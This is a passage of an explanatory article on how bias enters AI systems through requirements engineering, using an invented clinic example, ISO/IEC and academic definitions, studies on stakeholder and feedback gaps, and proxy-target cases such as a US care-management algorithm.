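# How Bias Enters AI Systems Through Requirements Engineering

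## What is requirements bias, and how does it differ from biased data?

Requirements engineering is the part of software development where people decide what a system is for, whom it must serve and how they will judge its success. The resulting requirements state what the system must do, for whom, under what limits, or how well. Requirements bias is a systematic disadvantage to some people that originates in those statements, in the assumptions behind them, or in what they leave out. Discussions of unfair AI more often start from the data that a model learns from, but a team can collect better data without reducing a disadvantage that it wrote into the system's purpose.

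### Requirements engineering in one small system

In an invented example, many patients at an outpatient clinic miss their appointments. The receptionists have time for forty reminder calls a day, and the clinic orders software to choose whom to call. Standard accounts, such as the one in *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025), divide the requirements work into elicitation, analysis, specification, validation and management.

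Elicitation means finding out what the system should do. At a clinic, for example, an analyst interviews the manager, sits with the receptionists for a morning and reads the policy on missed appointments. This produces interview notes, a list of stakeholders and a list of candidate requirements. The *Glossary of Requirements Engineering Terminology* (Glinz, 2025) defines a stakeholder as anyone who influences the requirements or is affected by the system, which includes a patient who never sees the software. The *SWEBOK Guide*, a standard reference on accepted software engineering practice, also includes people who may be harmed if the project succeeds. It recommends a stakeholder analysis partly because requirements otherwise tend to favour whoever is better represented.

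During analysis, the team works out what the candidate requirements imply and where they conflict. The manager wants full clinics and the nurses want the sickest patients seen, but forty calls cannot fully serve both aims. The two sides negotiate and agree on a list of requirements in order of priority.

During specification, the team puts that list into a document called the requirements specification. Many teams write it as user stories, such as "As a receptionist, I want a daily list of forty patients to call, so that fewer appointments go unused." Each story has acceptance criteria, which are tests the software must pass before the client accepts it. For this story, the criterion might be that calling patients on the daily list saves a fifth more appointments than calling patients picked at random.

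During validation, the analyst takes the document back to the stakeholders and asks whether it describes what they need. The output is a review record with corrections and, eventually, a sign-off. Glossaries distinguish validation from verification. Glinz describes validation as checking whether the team specified the right requirements, and verification as checking whether it specified them correctly.

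Requirements management covers everything afterwards. When the clinic wants text messages as well, somebody files a change request, and the team updates the specification and its trace links, which connect each requirement to its origin and to the related code and tests. In practice the five activities overlap. Agile teams, which build software in short cycles, repeat them for each new feature.

For a system that learns from data, the team must also choose a target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. The clinic cares about patients getting the treatment they need, but no database records that, so the team uses attendance as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the outcome that matters. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) draws on an interview study by Vogelsang and Borg, who found that requirements for machine learning have to cover the training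 data, the data that arrive in operation, and the model's behaviour. This is because much of the system's behaviour is no longer determined by code that a programmer wrote. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes the model as a specification learned from data, so the system can behave wrongly even when the code is correct.

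Now suppose the team asks the software to save as many appointments as possible with forty voice calls. The software puts deaf patients who cannot use a voice call at the bottom of the list, along with night-shift workers who are asleep at ten in the morning, and still meets its acceptance criterion.

### Bias, fairness and disparity

The most direct definition of requirements bias in an international document comes from *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a technical report by a joint committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC, numbered ISO/IEC TR 24027. Singapore has since adopted it as a national reference, listed in the Singapore Standards eShop (2026).

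ISO/IEC define bias neutrally, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". Every classifier is biased in this sense, because one that treated all inputs alike would put them all in the same class. For effects on people, ISO/IEC use the words fairness and unfairness, but they decline to define fairness because it varies with culture, generation and political opinion. Their examples show that bias and unfairness can occur separately. A university that mostly hires people with relevant qualifications has a biased policy that can be fair, while a policy of rejecting every applicant is unbiased, though qualified applicants would still call it unfair. Requirements bias is bias in the narrower, everyday sense of a difference in treatment that leaves somebody worse off.

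A disparity is a measured difference between groups in decisions, errors or outcomes. If deaf patients miss 20% of their appointments and hearing patients miss 8%, the disparity is 12 percentage points, but that number alone is not enough to determine whether anyone has acted unjustly. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, on which law or policy restricts unequal treatment. The clinic's software disadvantages deaf patients and night workers in much the same way, but of the two characteristics, usually only disability is protected.

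Maghool and Ceravolo (2026) argue in *The Gold in Bias* that bias has meaning only relative to a goal or reference, meaning what the system should optimise and whom it serves. Requirements are normally that reference, so bias in the requirements themselves is hard to identify. The *SWEBOK Guide* defines a defect as an observable difference between what software is intended to do and what it does. The clinic's software shows no such difference, so anyone who calls its behaviour wrong has to appeal to something outside the specification, such as the patients' needs or the law.

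### Two routes from ISO/IEC, and a third from software engineering

Clause 6.2.10 of the technical report, headed "Requirements bias", is only six sentences long. It contains two quite different mechanisms.

Requirements bias can start with the developers' own lives. ISO/IEC give the example of well-off developers who make unspoken assumptions about hardware that do not hold for all users. More generally, ISO/IEC expect cognitive bias to draw developers' attention to conditions like their own, which may not represent those of the target users. At the clinic, an analyst who always has a phone within reach may not think to ask whether every patient can take a call during office hours.

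Bias can also enter through the quantity that training optimises. ISO/IEC write that "Naive translations of system requirements into utility equations can create requirements bias." They give no example, but the clinic is one. Let $p_i$ be the chance that patient $i$ attends without a call, and $q_i$ the chance after one. Software that saves as many appointments as possible picks the forty patients with the largest gain, $q_i - p_i$. This formula leaves out the harm a missed visit does, $h_i$. Ranking patients by $h_i(q_i - p_i)$ would be closer to the clinic's real purpose, and would move a seriously ill night-shift worker with a small but real gain up the list.

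The new formula does not help a deaf patient who cannot use a voice call. For that patient $q_i = p_i$, so the product is zero however large $h_i$ is. The fault is the assumption that everyone can take a call, and the remedy is another way of reaching people, such as text messages. Both mechanisms can therefore affect the same short list of calls, and fixing one does not fix the other.

ISO/IEC classifies requirements bias as a human cognitive bias. This fits projected assumptions, but it fits the choice of what to optimise less well. A team with no prejudice and a reasonably accurate picture of its users can still pick a poor formula because attendance is easy to count. Research on algorithmic fairness treats that choice separately as "problem formulation", the name Passi and Barocas gave it in a 2019 field study.

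*Software Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Freire and Fronchetti, 2024), a review of software engineering research on fairness, describes requirements bias as bias in specifications or user requirements that affects which functions a team defines or prioritizes. It traces the bias to a different cause, namely limited diversity and a lack of inclusiveness when teams gather requirements. This explanation overlaps with the first ISO/IEC mechanism, since a deaf patient at the workshop would probably have raised the problem of voice calls. It explains much less about the second, because participants who never see the formula cannot object to it, and a workshop with every group present could still approve "save as many appointments as possible" as a sensible goal.

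The review proposes the broader concept of fairness debt. Technical debt is an established metaphor for shortcuts in code that save effort now but create more work later. De Souza Santos and colleagues extend it to choices that bring a short-term benefit, make later change costly or unfeasible, and significantly harm society. Requirements bias is one of eight causes in their scheme, alongside cognitive, design, historical, model, societal, testing and training bias. One cause can lead to another. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026), which builds on the scheme, gives the example of an unaddressed requirements bias that becomes design or testing bias later in development.

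Very little research stands behind the review's requirements entry. Of the 39 papers reviewed, three named requirements bias as a cause of unfairness, compared with 14 for design bias and 10 for training bias. The team found the papers by searching by hand through leading software engineering conferences and journals from 2014 to 2023, and the earliest was from 2017. Three researchers extracted the findings, and a fourth repeated the work on a random sample and disagreed on only two papers. Of the 39 papers, 22 dealt with testing, 10 with design and implementation, and 7 with software engineering in general.

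These figures measure researchers' attention, not how often biased requirements cause harm in real projects. They may understate that attention, because none of the venues the review lists specialises in requirements engineering. Still, researchers who mostly study testing will mostly find problems that tests can reveal. Evidence from practitioners is equally limited. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) reports on four AI projects in a single organisation, where practitioners recognised six warning signs of fairness debt. The six include dataset imbalance, inadequate metrics and ad hoc testing. Requirements are not named, though "Context Oversimplification" and "Homogeneous Team Composition" sound close to the two explanations based on people.

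### An older account

The idea predates both documents by a quarter of a century. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. A credit system that turns down people with consistently poor payment records discriminates systematically, but on their view it is not biased, because the refusal is reasonable.

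"Bias in Computer Systems" (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) sorts bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and the attitudes of a system's designers. Technical bias arises from technical constraints and choices, including attempts to express human concepts in a form a computer can handle. Emergent bias appears only in use, for instance when a system's users differ in some important way from the people its designers had in mind.

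Requirements bias does not fit neatly into any one of these categories. The clinic's formula resembles technical bias, since it reduces "patients get the care they need" to a count of attendance. The assumption about phones produces what Friedman and Nissenbaum would call emergent bias, which appears once real patients use the system. They date that bias from when the mismatch occurs, whereas a requirements engineer would date it from when somebody wrote down, or failed to write down, who the patients were. The earlier date is more useful to a project team because the team can still act at that point. Friedman and Nissenbaum also wanted systems to be judged on freedom from bias as well as reliability, accuracy and efficiency, which would in effect make it a requirement.

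### Telling requirements bias from data bias

ISO/IEC defines data bias as properties of data that, if not addressed, lead a system to perform better or worse for different groups. One way to distinguish it from requirements bias is to ask whether a group would still be disadvantaged if the data were complete and accurate and the model made no errors. Perfect data would have no missing groups, wrong labels or patchy records. A perfect model would also have no faults from engineering choices, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. Any remaining disadvantage comes from what people asked the system to do, or from conditions in the world that they told it to take as given.

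One of the ISO/IEC examples is clearly a case of requirements bias. An algorithm for screening CVs favours candidates with years of continuous service, and so marks down carers who return to work after a break. If the employer asked for that preference, a perfect model trained on perfect data would still mark carers down, perhaps more precisely. The only remedy is to ask whether the employer needs continuous service.

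A disadvantage that would remain even with perfect data is not automatically unjust. A hospital that requires its surgeons to have a medical licence will reject some groups more often than others even if its data are perfect, and few people would want it to drop the requirement. The test identifies the source of a disadvantage, but somebody still has to judge whether the requirement is justified.

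ISO/IEC point out that a face recognition system trained on the faces of only one gender or one race is likely to recognise other people less well. If the specification required a system that works for everyone, the requirement was sound and the fault lies in the data, because the images collected did not represent everyone. If the data included the missing faces and the model made no errors, the disadvantage would disappear.

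That verdict depends on the specification. If the specification asked only for high average accuracy and didn't say whom the images should show, the gap in the data began as a gap in the requirements. The same difficulty arises in parole decisions. A model meant to predict whether a released prisoner will commit another crime has to learn from records of arrests and convictions, and ISO/IEC note that attitudes to ethnicity and poverty influence both. The prisoner's score is the same whether the requirement reads "predict reoffending" or "predict re-arrest", but the wording changes where the test places the fault. If the requirement is to predict reoffending, the records are inaccurate and the fault is in the data. If it is to predict re-arrest, the records are accurate, but even a flawless model would reproduce the pattern of policing, so the fault is in the requirement.

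A Spanish project on AI for age-related diseases had a smaller version of the problem. *Bias by Design?* (Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés, 2025) describes a study of hearing loss that sorted participants by a standard list of occupations, which had no entry for homemakers. When the researchers added one, 35% of the women and none of the men fell into it. Arias-Duart and colleagues class this as a labelling bias, which is a problem with the data. But checking the data for completeness against the original list could not have found the omission, because it came from the decision about what to record. That decision matters in a study of hearing loss because a person's workplace affects how much noise they live with.

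The wider literature is also inconsistent about this boundary. Arias-Duart and colleagues compared nine published schemes for classifying the sources of bias in AI. Five include a stage before data collection, under names such as "conception" or "problem scope". The other four begin with the data, so an analyst using one of them would have to record the missing homemakers as a data problem, no matter who chose the list.

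## Whose needs and assumptions get into the requirements?

Elicitation involves many choices like the one that left homemakers off the list of occupations, and each can leave people out long before anyone trains a model. Analysts' habits of thought also affect what they hear and write down.

### Where people drop out

Paying clients, direct users and other people affected by a system have very different amounts of influence over a project. The client can refuse to accept the software, and users can complain about it every day, but people who are affected without using it often don't know it exists. At the outpatient clinic, the manager pays for the system, the receptionists use its call list, and the patients are affected by it. For a lending system, the three groups are the bank, its loan officers and the applicants.

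Textbook definitions of a stakeholder cover all of these people, but Ayoola, Kuutila and colleagues (2024) note in *User Personas Improve Social Sustainability by Encouraging Software Developers to Deprioritize Antisocial Features* that teams often consider only the most obvious or prominent ones. The user story format does not correct this, because it names the person who wants a feature but has no place for the people it affects. Ayoola and colleagues wrote a backlog, a list of features waiting for development, for an experiment on facial recognition in a shopping mall. Two of its stories include shoppers only as a source of data. In one, a store owner wants to track where shoppers go after they leave the shop, and in the other, a marketing manager wants to analyse their emotional responses to advertisements.

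Counting somebody as a stakeholder does not ensure that they take part in the requirements work. The clinic's analyst will probably ask the manager whom to talk to, and the manager will suggest staff and perhaps a few patients who already help the clinic, who are unlikely to be the ones missing appointments. If the workshop starts at ten in the morning, night-shift workers will be asleep. A deaf patient who attends will follow little of it unless somebody has booked an interpreter.

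Even people who attend may not get their own needs across. *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2019) argues from psychological research that analyst and user construct preferences together during an interview, and that these preferences are fleeting. Yet analysts often talk as if users already had requirements and only needed to hand them over. If an analyst asks a patient what time of day the clinic should phone, most patients will name a time. The answer goes into the notes as the patient's requirement, although it was the analyst who assumed that the clinic should phone.

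Somebody then has to settle the conflicts, such as the one between the clinic's manager and its nurses. The outcome depends partly on what people think a requirement is. Mohanani and colleagues argue that in requirements engineering, a requirement is whatever the client demands, and success means delivering what the parties agreed. In user-centred design, a requirement is whatever people need. If the owner of a funeral home insists on a website in Comic Sans, a requirements engineer records the typeface as a requirement, while a user-centred designer chooses a more sober one. When the client's demands determine the requirements, a patient's need survives a conflict only if somebody with a say in the decision supports it.

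### Who leaves a review, and who never does

Teams can also learn what users need by reading what they write online. In *Unveiling Inclusiveness-Related User Feedback in Mobile Applications*, Arony, Li and colleagues (2023) gathered posts about 50 of the most popular apps from Reddit, the Google Play Store and X. Two researchers labelled a random sample of more than 22,000 posts. A post counted as inclusiveness-related if the writer could not use an app or feature and attributed this to belonging to a particular group, such as people with a disability, people in a certain country or owners of a certain device.

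Such posts made up only about 4% to 5% of the sample, depending on which of the paper's two totals is used (1,211 in the text or 826 in a table). On either count, more than 10% of the Reddit posts qualified, compared with less than 1% of the posts on X, so a team that read only X would have seen very little of the problem.

Arony and colleagues sorted the complaints into algorithmic bias, technology, demography, accessibility and other human values. Some complaints translate almost directly into a requirement. A blind person gave up on the chat app Discord because registration involved a visual test and the accessible alternative did not work. A deaf user of Telegram relied on a bot that turned voice messages into text, until an update put that function behind a paywall. Someone in South Africa could not unlock an account on X because the phone verification menu left out the country's dialling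 code. Other complaints are less clearly about exclusion, such as one about a video app that failed on the user's home wifi. The researchers recorded what users perceived and did not check whether the apps had treated them unfairly.

A company with millions of reviews will want software to find these posts, but the software will miss some too. Arony and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, on 1,000 posts, of which 5% were about inclusiveness. Without examples, the model found 61% of them. After further training on labelled posts, it found 78%, but only 28% of the posts it flagged were relevant.

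Filtering user feedback cannot reveal the needs of people who never post any. For *Voice of the Users*, Tizard, Rietz and colleagues surveyed 1,040 software users in 2019 and another 936 in 2020. Men reported writing more feedback than women, and heavy users of phones and computers reported writing more than light users. People between 35 and 45 reported writing the most, whether on app stores, product forums or social media. The most common reasons for not giving feedback were looking for an existing answer instead, switching to another app, and expecting a fix to take too long. Many respondents came from a pool made up mostly of students at one German university, and a survey taken mainly online will miss people who avoid online forms.

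The gender gap also seems to depend on the country. Tizard and colleagues cite earlier research that used usernames to guess the gender of reviewers on Apple's app store. It attributed 83% of the reviews in India to men, but 67% of those in Australia to women.

Who gives feedback matters because different groups of users raise different problems. *Do User Backgrounds Matter?*, which covers 2,911 tweets and app reviews, found that women submit more bug reports than men in tweets. A team that hears mostly from men could therefore miss bugs as well as feature requests. Much less is known about other groups. Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman wrote in *Along the Margins* (2023) that they knew of no earlier research on how marginalised communities give feedback about software. Teams also receive feedback that isn't genuine. *On the Automated Processing of User Feedback* (2024) describes fake and paid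 reviews as a significant presence even in moderated app stores.

A team that ranks problems by the number of complaints gives less weight to groups that post less often. Suppose a group makes up a share $s$ of all users, and its members post at $r$ times the rate of everyone else. The group then writes a share $rs/(rs + 1 - s)$ of the posts. If 10% of users rely on a screen reader and post half as often as the rest, they write about 5% of the posts, and their problems rank lower as a result. For people who cannot get into the app at all, $r$ may be close to zero, so the users who are most completely excluded can be the ones who complain least. The clinic's patients are in a worse position still. Only the receptionists use the software, so the patients have nothing to review, and those who never get a call have no reason to suspect that there is a list.

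### Habits of thought

Cognitive biases are systematic deviations from optimal reasoning, and they need not involve any attitude toward a social group. An analyst's cognitive bias turns into requirements bias when the idea that comes to mind most easily fits some people's lives but not others'.

Anchoring is sticking too closely to an initial value or idea. If the clinic's manager opens the first meeting by asking for a list of people to call, the team may spend its time on the order of the list and treat text messages as an afterthought. Fixation is paying too much attention to one aspect of a situation, particularly a self-imposed obstacle. The receptionists have time for only forty calls a day, but the team has fixated on calls if it assumes that the clinic can therefore reach only forty patients.

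The framing effect is the tendency to respond differently to the same facts when they are worded differently. If deaf patients miss 20% of their appointments, a workshop told only that they attend 80% may see no problem. Confirmation bias is the tendency to give too much attention to evidence that supports an existing belief. An analyst who believes reminder calls work might interview only patients who answered the phone, and conclude that patients like being called.

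These are plausible stories about one clinic, and research on the subject is patchy. Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, mapped research published up to 2016. They found 65 articles on 37 biases, most often anchoring (26 articles), confirmation bias (23) and overconfidence (16). Little of this research concerned requirements, which account for 15 of the 142 entries in the tally of biases by area of work, compared with 44 for project management.

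Research is scarcest on the biases that bear most directly on unfairness. Only two articles examined a social bias, and both studied the bandwagon effect, the tendency to go along with the majority. The mapping team searched by name for stereotype bias and cultural bias, but neither is among the 37 biases it found.

One article in the collection suggests that clients come to dominate because professionals accept their requirements uncritically to save mental effort. It also argues that professionals accept a team leader's suggestions because others do. Mohanani and colleagues found this argument plausible but knew of no empirical test. They also found no strong evidence for any technique meant to reduce bias in software work. Because just warning people about bias rarely helps, they favour changing the task. In planning poker, for example, team members reveal their estimates of a job at the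 same time, so nobody can anchor on the first one.

### The same list as "requirements" and as "ideas"

Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph tested the framing effect on requirements in an experiment. They gave postgraduate students a list of 25 desired features for a health and fitness app and an hour to sketch a design on paper. Each student received one of two versions of the list at random. One version called the features "ideas" and used wording like "The system might measure calorie intake". The other called them "requirements" and replaced "might" with "shall".

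The team ran the experiment with 42 students in Lancaster, then with 34 in Oulu, where the requirements were also sorted into five priority levels. All the students had at least a year of software development experience. Two judges scored each design from 1 to 5 for originality and for practicality, without knowing which list it was based on.

| | Mean score, "ideas" | Mean score, "requirements" | Cliff's delta (95% interval) |
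|---|---|---|---|
| Originality, Lancaster | 3.43 | 2.67 | −0.49 (−0.74 to −0.13) |
| Originality, Oulu | 3.06 | 2.06 | −0.43 (−0.71 to −0.05) |
| Practicality, Lancaster | 2.52 | 3.48 | 0.41 (0.06 to 0.67) |
| Practicality, Oulu | 1.94 | 3.12 | 0.46 (0.07 to 0.73) |

Cliff's delta compares every student in one group with every student in the other. It is the share of comparisons in which the "requirements" student scored higher, minus the share in which the "ideas" student did. It ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no difference. All four effects are statistically significant and fairly large, but the intervals are wide, and some reach almost to zero.

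Mohanani and colleagues propose that the word "requirement" causes fixation, in which designers rely on the list and stop questioning doubtful or conflicting items. Students with the "requirements" version rated the list as more important to their designs than students with the "ideas" version. The median rating for "requirements" was 4 out of 5 in both cities, while the median for "ideas" was 3 in Lancaster and 2 in Oulu. But students who rated the list as more important did not produce significantly less original designs, so this explanation remains partly a guess.

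These experiments did not test whether the designs excluded anyone. An unoriginal fitness app can serve disabled people well, and the more practical designs may have served more people. People with some development experience gave the same list more weight when it said "shall", and this smaller result is the one that applies to requirements bias. A team would probably be slow to question "the system shall call patients", no matter who first assumed that every patient can take a call. The same effect could also protect people, because a team would be equally slow to drop "the system shall offer a text message".

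### Two experiments on setting priorities

Once a team has a backlog, it must decide what to build, and it can still drop an unfair feature at that point. Ayoola and colleagues used their shopping mall to test whether two common tools help. One was a set of personas, fictional characters who represent different kinds of user and are ideally based on research. The other was a stakeholder map, a diagram of the people and groups that a project involves or affects.

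Researchers randomly assigned 79 computer science students to receive personas, a map, both or neither. Each student rated the priority of 27 user stories from 1 (don't implement) to 4 (high). Nine stories were prosocial, nine antisocial and nine neutral. Six people from varied cultural backgrounds had agreed on every label after four rounds of revision.

Personas alone cut the odds of a higher priority for an antisocial story by 58% compared with using neither tool (p = 0.009), and the average priority of those stories fell from 2.46 to 1.98. The map alone had no significant effect, and neither did the two tools together, though the average with both was also lower, at 2.15. Neither tool, alone or with the other, significantly raised the priority of prosocial stories.

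Personas worked alone, but not clearly when combined with a map. This inconsistency could be due to chance, since only 16 students received personas alone and the experiment fell short of its target of 104 participants. Because it used random assignment, the experiment is still the best evidence available on how to steer priorities, but it tested only one set of personas and one imaginary mall, and included no professionals.

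*Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness* (Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to study the team instead of its tools. In the study, 54 software engineering students worked in 27 random pairs on an AI system for assessing loans. Each pair had about an hour to discuss 24 user stories and rate them from 1 to 4. In one story, a loan officer wants the system to flag applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. In another, a customer with little credit history wants it to consider other evidence of creditworthiness. Three outside reviewers had sorted the stories into eight that promote fairness, eight that put it at risk and eight that don't affect it.

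Afterwards each student privately filled in an optional questionnaire on gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, disability and other characteristics. In 13 pairs at least one student identified as LGBTQIA+, and in 14 both identified as heterosexual. The table gives the average number of stories per pair. Two rows were calculated by subtraction, assuming that every pair rated every story.

| Stories per pair | LGBTQ-diverse (13 pairs) | Non-diverse (14 pairs) |
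|---|---|---|
| Fairness-risking, rejected (rated 1) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fairness-risking, low or medium priority | 1.31 | 2.29 |
| Fairness-risking, top priority (by subtraction) | 1.46 | 1.42 |
| Fairness-aligned, top priority (rated 4) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Fairness-aligned, low or medium priority | 5.54 | 5.00 |
| Fairness-aligned, rejected (by subtraction) | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Combined score: risking rejected plus aligned given top priority | 6.92 | 6.50 |

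On average, the diverse pairs rejected almost one more risky story than the non-diverse pairs, but gave top priority to about 0.5 fewer stories that promoted fairness. Magalhães and colleagues add these two kinds of decision together and conclude that the diverse pairs were more aligned with fairness. The combined gap is 0.42 out of a possible 16, or five or six of the 208 decisions that the 13 diverse pairs made about these stories, and could easily be due to chance. The results table gives averages but doesn't show how much pairs differed within each group, and the researchers ran no significance tests because they considered the sample too small.

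The extra rejections also make less difference than they seem to, because both groups gave top priority to about 1.4 or 1.5 of the risky stories and so would have built nearly the same number straight away. The groups differed over the remaining risky stories, which diverse pairs more often rejected and non-diverse pairs more often left at low or medium priority. That could matter in a real project, where a low-priority feature may eventually get built. Magalhães and colleagues also report that diverse pairs made slightly fewer errors (2.15 against 2.29), where an error is giving a risky story top priority or rejecting a fair one. The subtracted rows give 2.23 and 2.21, which is practically no difference.

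Another problem is that the researchers chose to group the pairs by sexual orientation only after the sessions, because this produced two groups of similar size. They had good reason not to ask beforehand, since people cannot be expected to disclose their orientation on request. But the groups may also have differed in gender, ethnicity or interest in the topic, and dividing the same pairs another way might have given a different result. A pair of two LGBTQIA+ students would also count as diverse, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of working in a mixed pair from the effect of the students' individual views.

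In their written reasons, diverse pairs wrote more about inclusion and non-discrimination, and non-diverse pairs more about business value and feasibility. There was plenty of overlap. One diverse pair aimed to reduce the bank's risks and raise its profit, and one non-diverse pair cited respect for human rights. Magalhães and colleagues write in their introduction that inclusive teams contribute directly to the fairness and reliability of AI systems, but the study did not test this, because nobody built a system. Its results are a reason to run a larger experiment, with the groups and the scoring fixed in advance.

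### Diverse teams or direct consultation

The belief that diverse teams build fairer software rests on more than that experiment. *No computation without representation* (2020) argues that a more diverse workforce would bring a direct understanding of real-world needs into product development.

*The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people on four AI projects at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. One recalled that having a deaf colleague made the team reconsider the assumptions behind its interaction design, where accessibility had been a side issue. Others said that mixed-gender teams had noticed defaults based on men's experience. These accounts come from people who were asked about diversity, and the study did not measure the resulting software. The deaf colleague's case still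 shows a plausible way for an assumption to come to light, because the colleague was there while the team could still change the design.

Belonging to a disadvantaged group may not be enough to make an engineer's code less biased. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) reports a field experiment in which about 400 machine learning engineers wrote algorithms to predict people's maths performance from job application details. The experiment found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased code, and most of the bias came from the training data. But engineers of the same gender tended to make the same errors, so averaging predictions across genders improved performance, while averaging two men's predictions compounded their shared mistakes.

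That evidence suggests that the benefit comes from the mix of people rather than from any one member. It may not carry over to requirements, however. All the engineers in the experiment had the same target to predict, so the main requirement was fixed before they started. A team also has to argue out differing opinions about whom the system should serve, because it cannot average them, and the person who spots the problem may be junior or outnumbered.

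Asking the affected people is a more direct way to get the missing knowledge than diversifying the team. People who live in low-income neighbourhoods could say a good deal about the extra scrutiny that applicants from those areas face, whereas a team member's sexual orientation has no obvious connection with it. Even a diverse team of six cannot include every group that a bank turns down, and its members share a profession and probably a comfortable income. A deaf engineer would immediately see the problem with a clinic's voice calls, but might not know which alternatives an 80-year-old deaf patient can use.

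Consultation has mostly the same weaknesses as elicitation in general. Somebody must think of the group, invite its members and make it possible for them to come, and the analyst's questions can still shape the answers. Arony and colleagues point out that design sessions with users become difficult once software is used around the world. Workshop participants are also absent when the team cuts the backlog a month later.

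None of these studies compared the two remedies, and the students in both prioritisation experiments did not speak to any shoppers or loan applicants. Until someone compares them, the case for consultation is stronger wherever a team already knows whom its system will affect, because those people know things that a colleague can only guess. Personas are cheaper, and one experiment with them had encouraging results. A language model can now draft a persona in seconds, but a good one still depends on research with real people. A mixed team is most likely to help before consultation begins, when someone has to notice that the invitation list leaves out, for example, people who cannot use a phone.

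## How does turning a goal into a prediction target create bias?

Even a team that consults everyone its system will affect must turn what those people want into something a model can predict. At the outpatient clinic, the goal "patients get the treatment they need" became a prediction of attendance, so a prediction counts as correct when it matches whether the patient attended.

### Three ways a target can disadvantage a group

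An employer who wants software to pick good sales staff has to define "good" by something on record, such as sales figures. Passi and Barocas (2019) use this example in *Problem Formulation and Fairness* to explain three ways a target can disadvantage a group. Solon Barocas and the lawyer Andrew Selbst had set out these three ways in a 2016 article.

One way a prediction target can create bias is by being unevenly distributed between groups. If women in the firm have lower sales than men, perhaps because managers gave them poorer territories, even a model that predicts sales perfectly will recommend fewer women. The employer may have a sound business reason for predicting sales. It may also have overlooked another target that would serve the business just as well with a smaller gap, or have chosen sales deliberately because they correlate with sex.

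Bias can also enter when the records measure the target less accurately for some groups. For example, a crime-prediction model trained on arrest records learns the racial bias in them. Its accuracy score cannot reveal this bias because the test data come from the same records.

Inaccurate outcome records lead to more unfairness when the rest of the data reveal people's group membership. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports experiments that varied the amount of bias in the recorded outcomes. The "proxies" in its title are features that reveal a person's group, not substitute targets. Unfairness was worst on the four datasets whose features revealed group membership most strongly. On two others, one of US census data and one of criminal justice records, even the maximum bias made no significant difference.

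Third, bias can enter when the target is harder to predict for some people than for others. If the available data separate strong from weak applicants well in one group and poorly in another, the system makes more errors about the second group.

### A care programme with 200 places

Suppose a health insurer runs a care programme for its sickest patients and uses next year's spending as a proxy for need. Groups A and B are equally ill, but patients in B get less care for the same illness, so the insurer spends 1,000 per unit of need in A and 600 in B.

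| Group | Patients | Need per patient | Spending per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 10 | 10,000 |
| A | 800 | 2 | 2,000 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 6,000 |
| B | 800 | 2 | 1,200 |

If the insurer's model predicted every patient's spending exactly and the programme had 200 places, the model would select the 200 patients who will cost 10,000 each, all from group A. Ranking by need instead would leave 400 patients tied for the 200 places, and breaking the ties at random would give each group 100 places on average.

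| Places | Ranked by spending | Ranked by need, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 from A, 0 from B | 100 from each |
| 400 | 200 from each | 200 from each |
| 1,200 | 1,000 from A, 200 from B | 600 from each |

With 400 places, the two rankings select the same patients, because the sickest patients in B still cost more than the healthier patients in A. With 1,200 places, the rankings differ again, this time over the patients with 2 units of need. An insurer that ran a pilot with 400 places would find no disparity, but could then create one by changing the size of the programme, even if the model stayed the same.

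Adding up the need the programme serves would not reveal the problem either. With 200 places, the patients selected under each ranking have a total of 2,000 units of need, and the totals also match in the other two rows.

In general, let $Y$ be the thing that matters, $T$ the target, $G$ the group, and $t$ the value of $T$ at which the places run out. A flawless predictor of $T$ treats equally needy people differently if, for some level of need $y$ found in both groups,

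$$\Pr(T > t \mid Y = y,\, G = A) \neq \Pr(T > t \mid Y = y,\, G = B).$$

In the example, $T = r_G Y$, with $r_A = 1{,}000$ and $r_B = 600$. A patient in A gets a place if their need is above $t/r_A$, while a patient in B needs to be above $t/r_B$, which is two-thirds higher. Patients in B whose need lies between these thresholds miss out. With 200 places, $t$ could be 8,000, which puts the thresholds at 8 and 13.3 and excludes every patient in B with 10 units of need. With 400 places, $t$ could be 4,000, which puts the thresholds at 4 and 6.7, and no patient's need falls between them.

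If needs varied more, patients in A would also rank above sicker patients in B. For example, someone in A with 7 units of need would cost 7,000 and outrank someone in B with 10 units.

As with the parole model, the requirement determines which of Barocas and Selbst's routes applies here. If the insurer asked for the patients who will cost the most, the records are accurate and spending is unevenly distributed. If it asked for the patients with the greatest need, spending is an inaccurate measure that understates need in B by 40% relative to A.

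### The American care-management algorithm

Many US health systems run such a programme, called "high-risk care management". It gives patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments, and commercial software helps to choose the patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and included the software's inputs and scores as well as the patients' costs, diagnoses and laboratory results.

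The software used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs for the next year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The scores predicted cost with little racial bias, but Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

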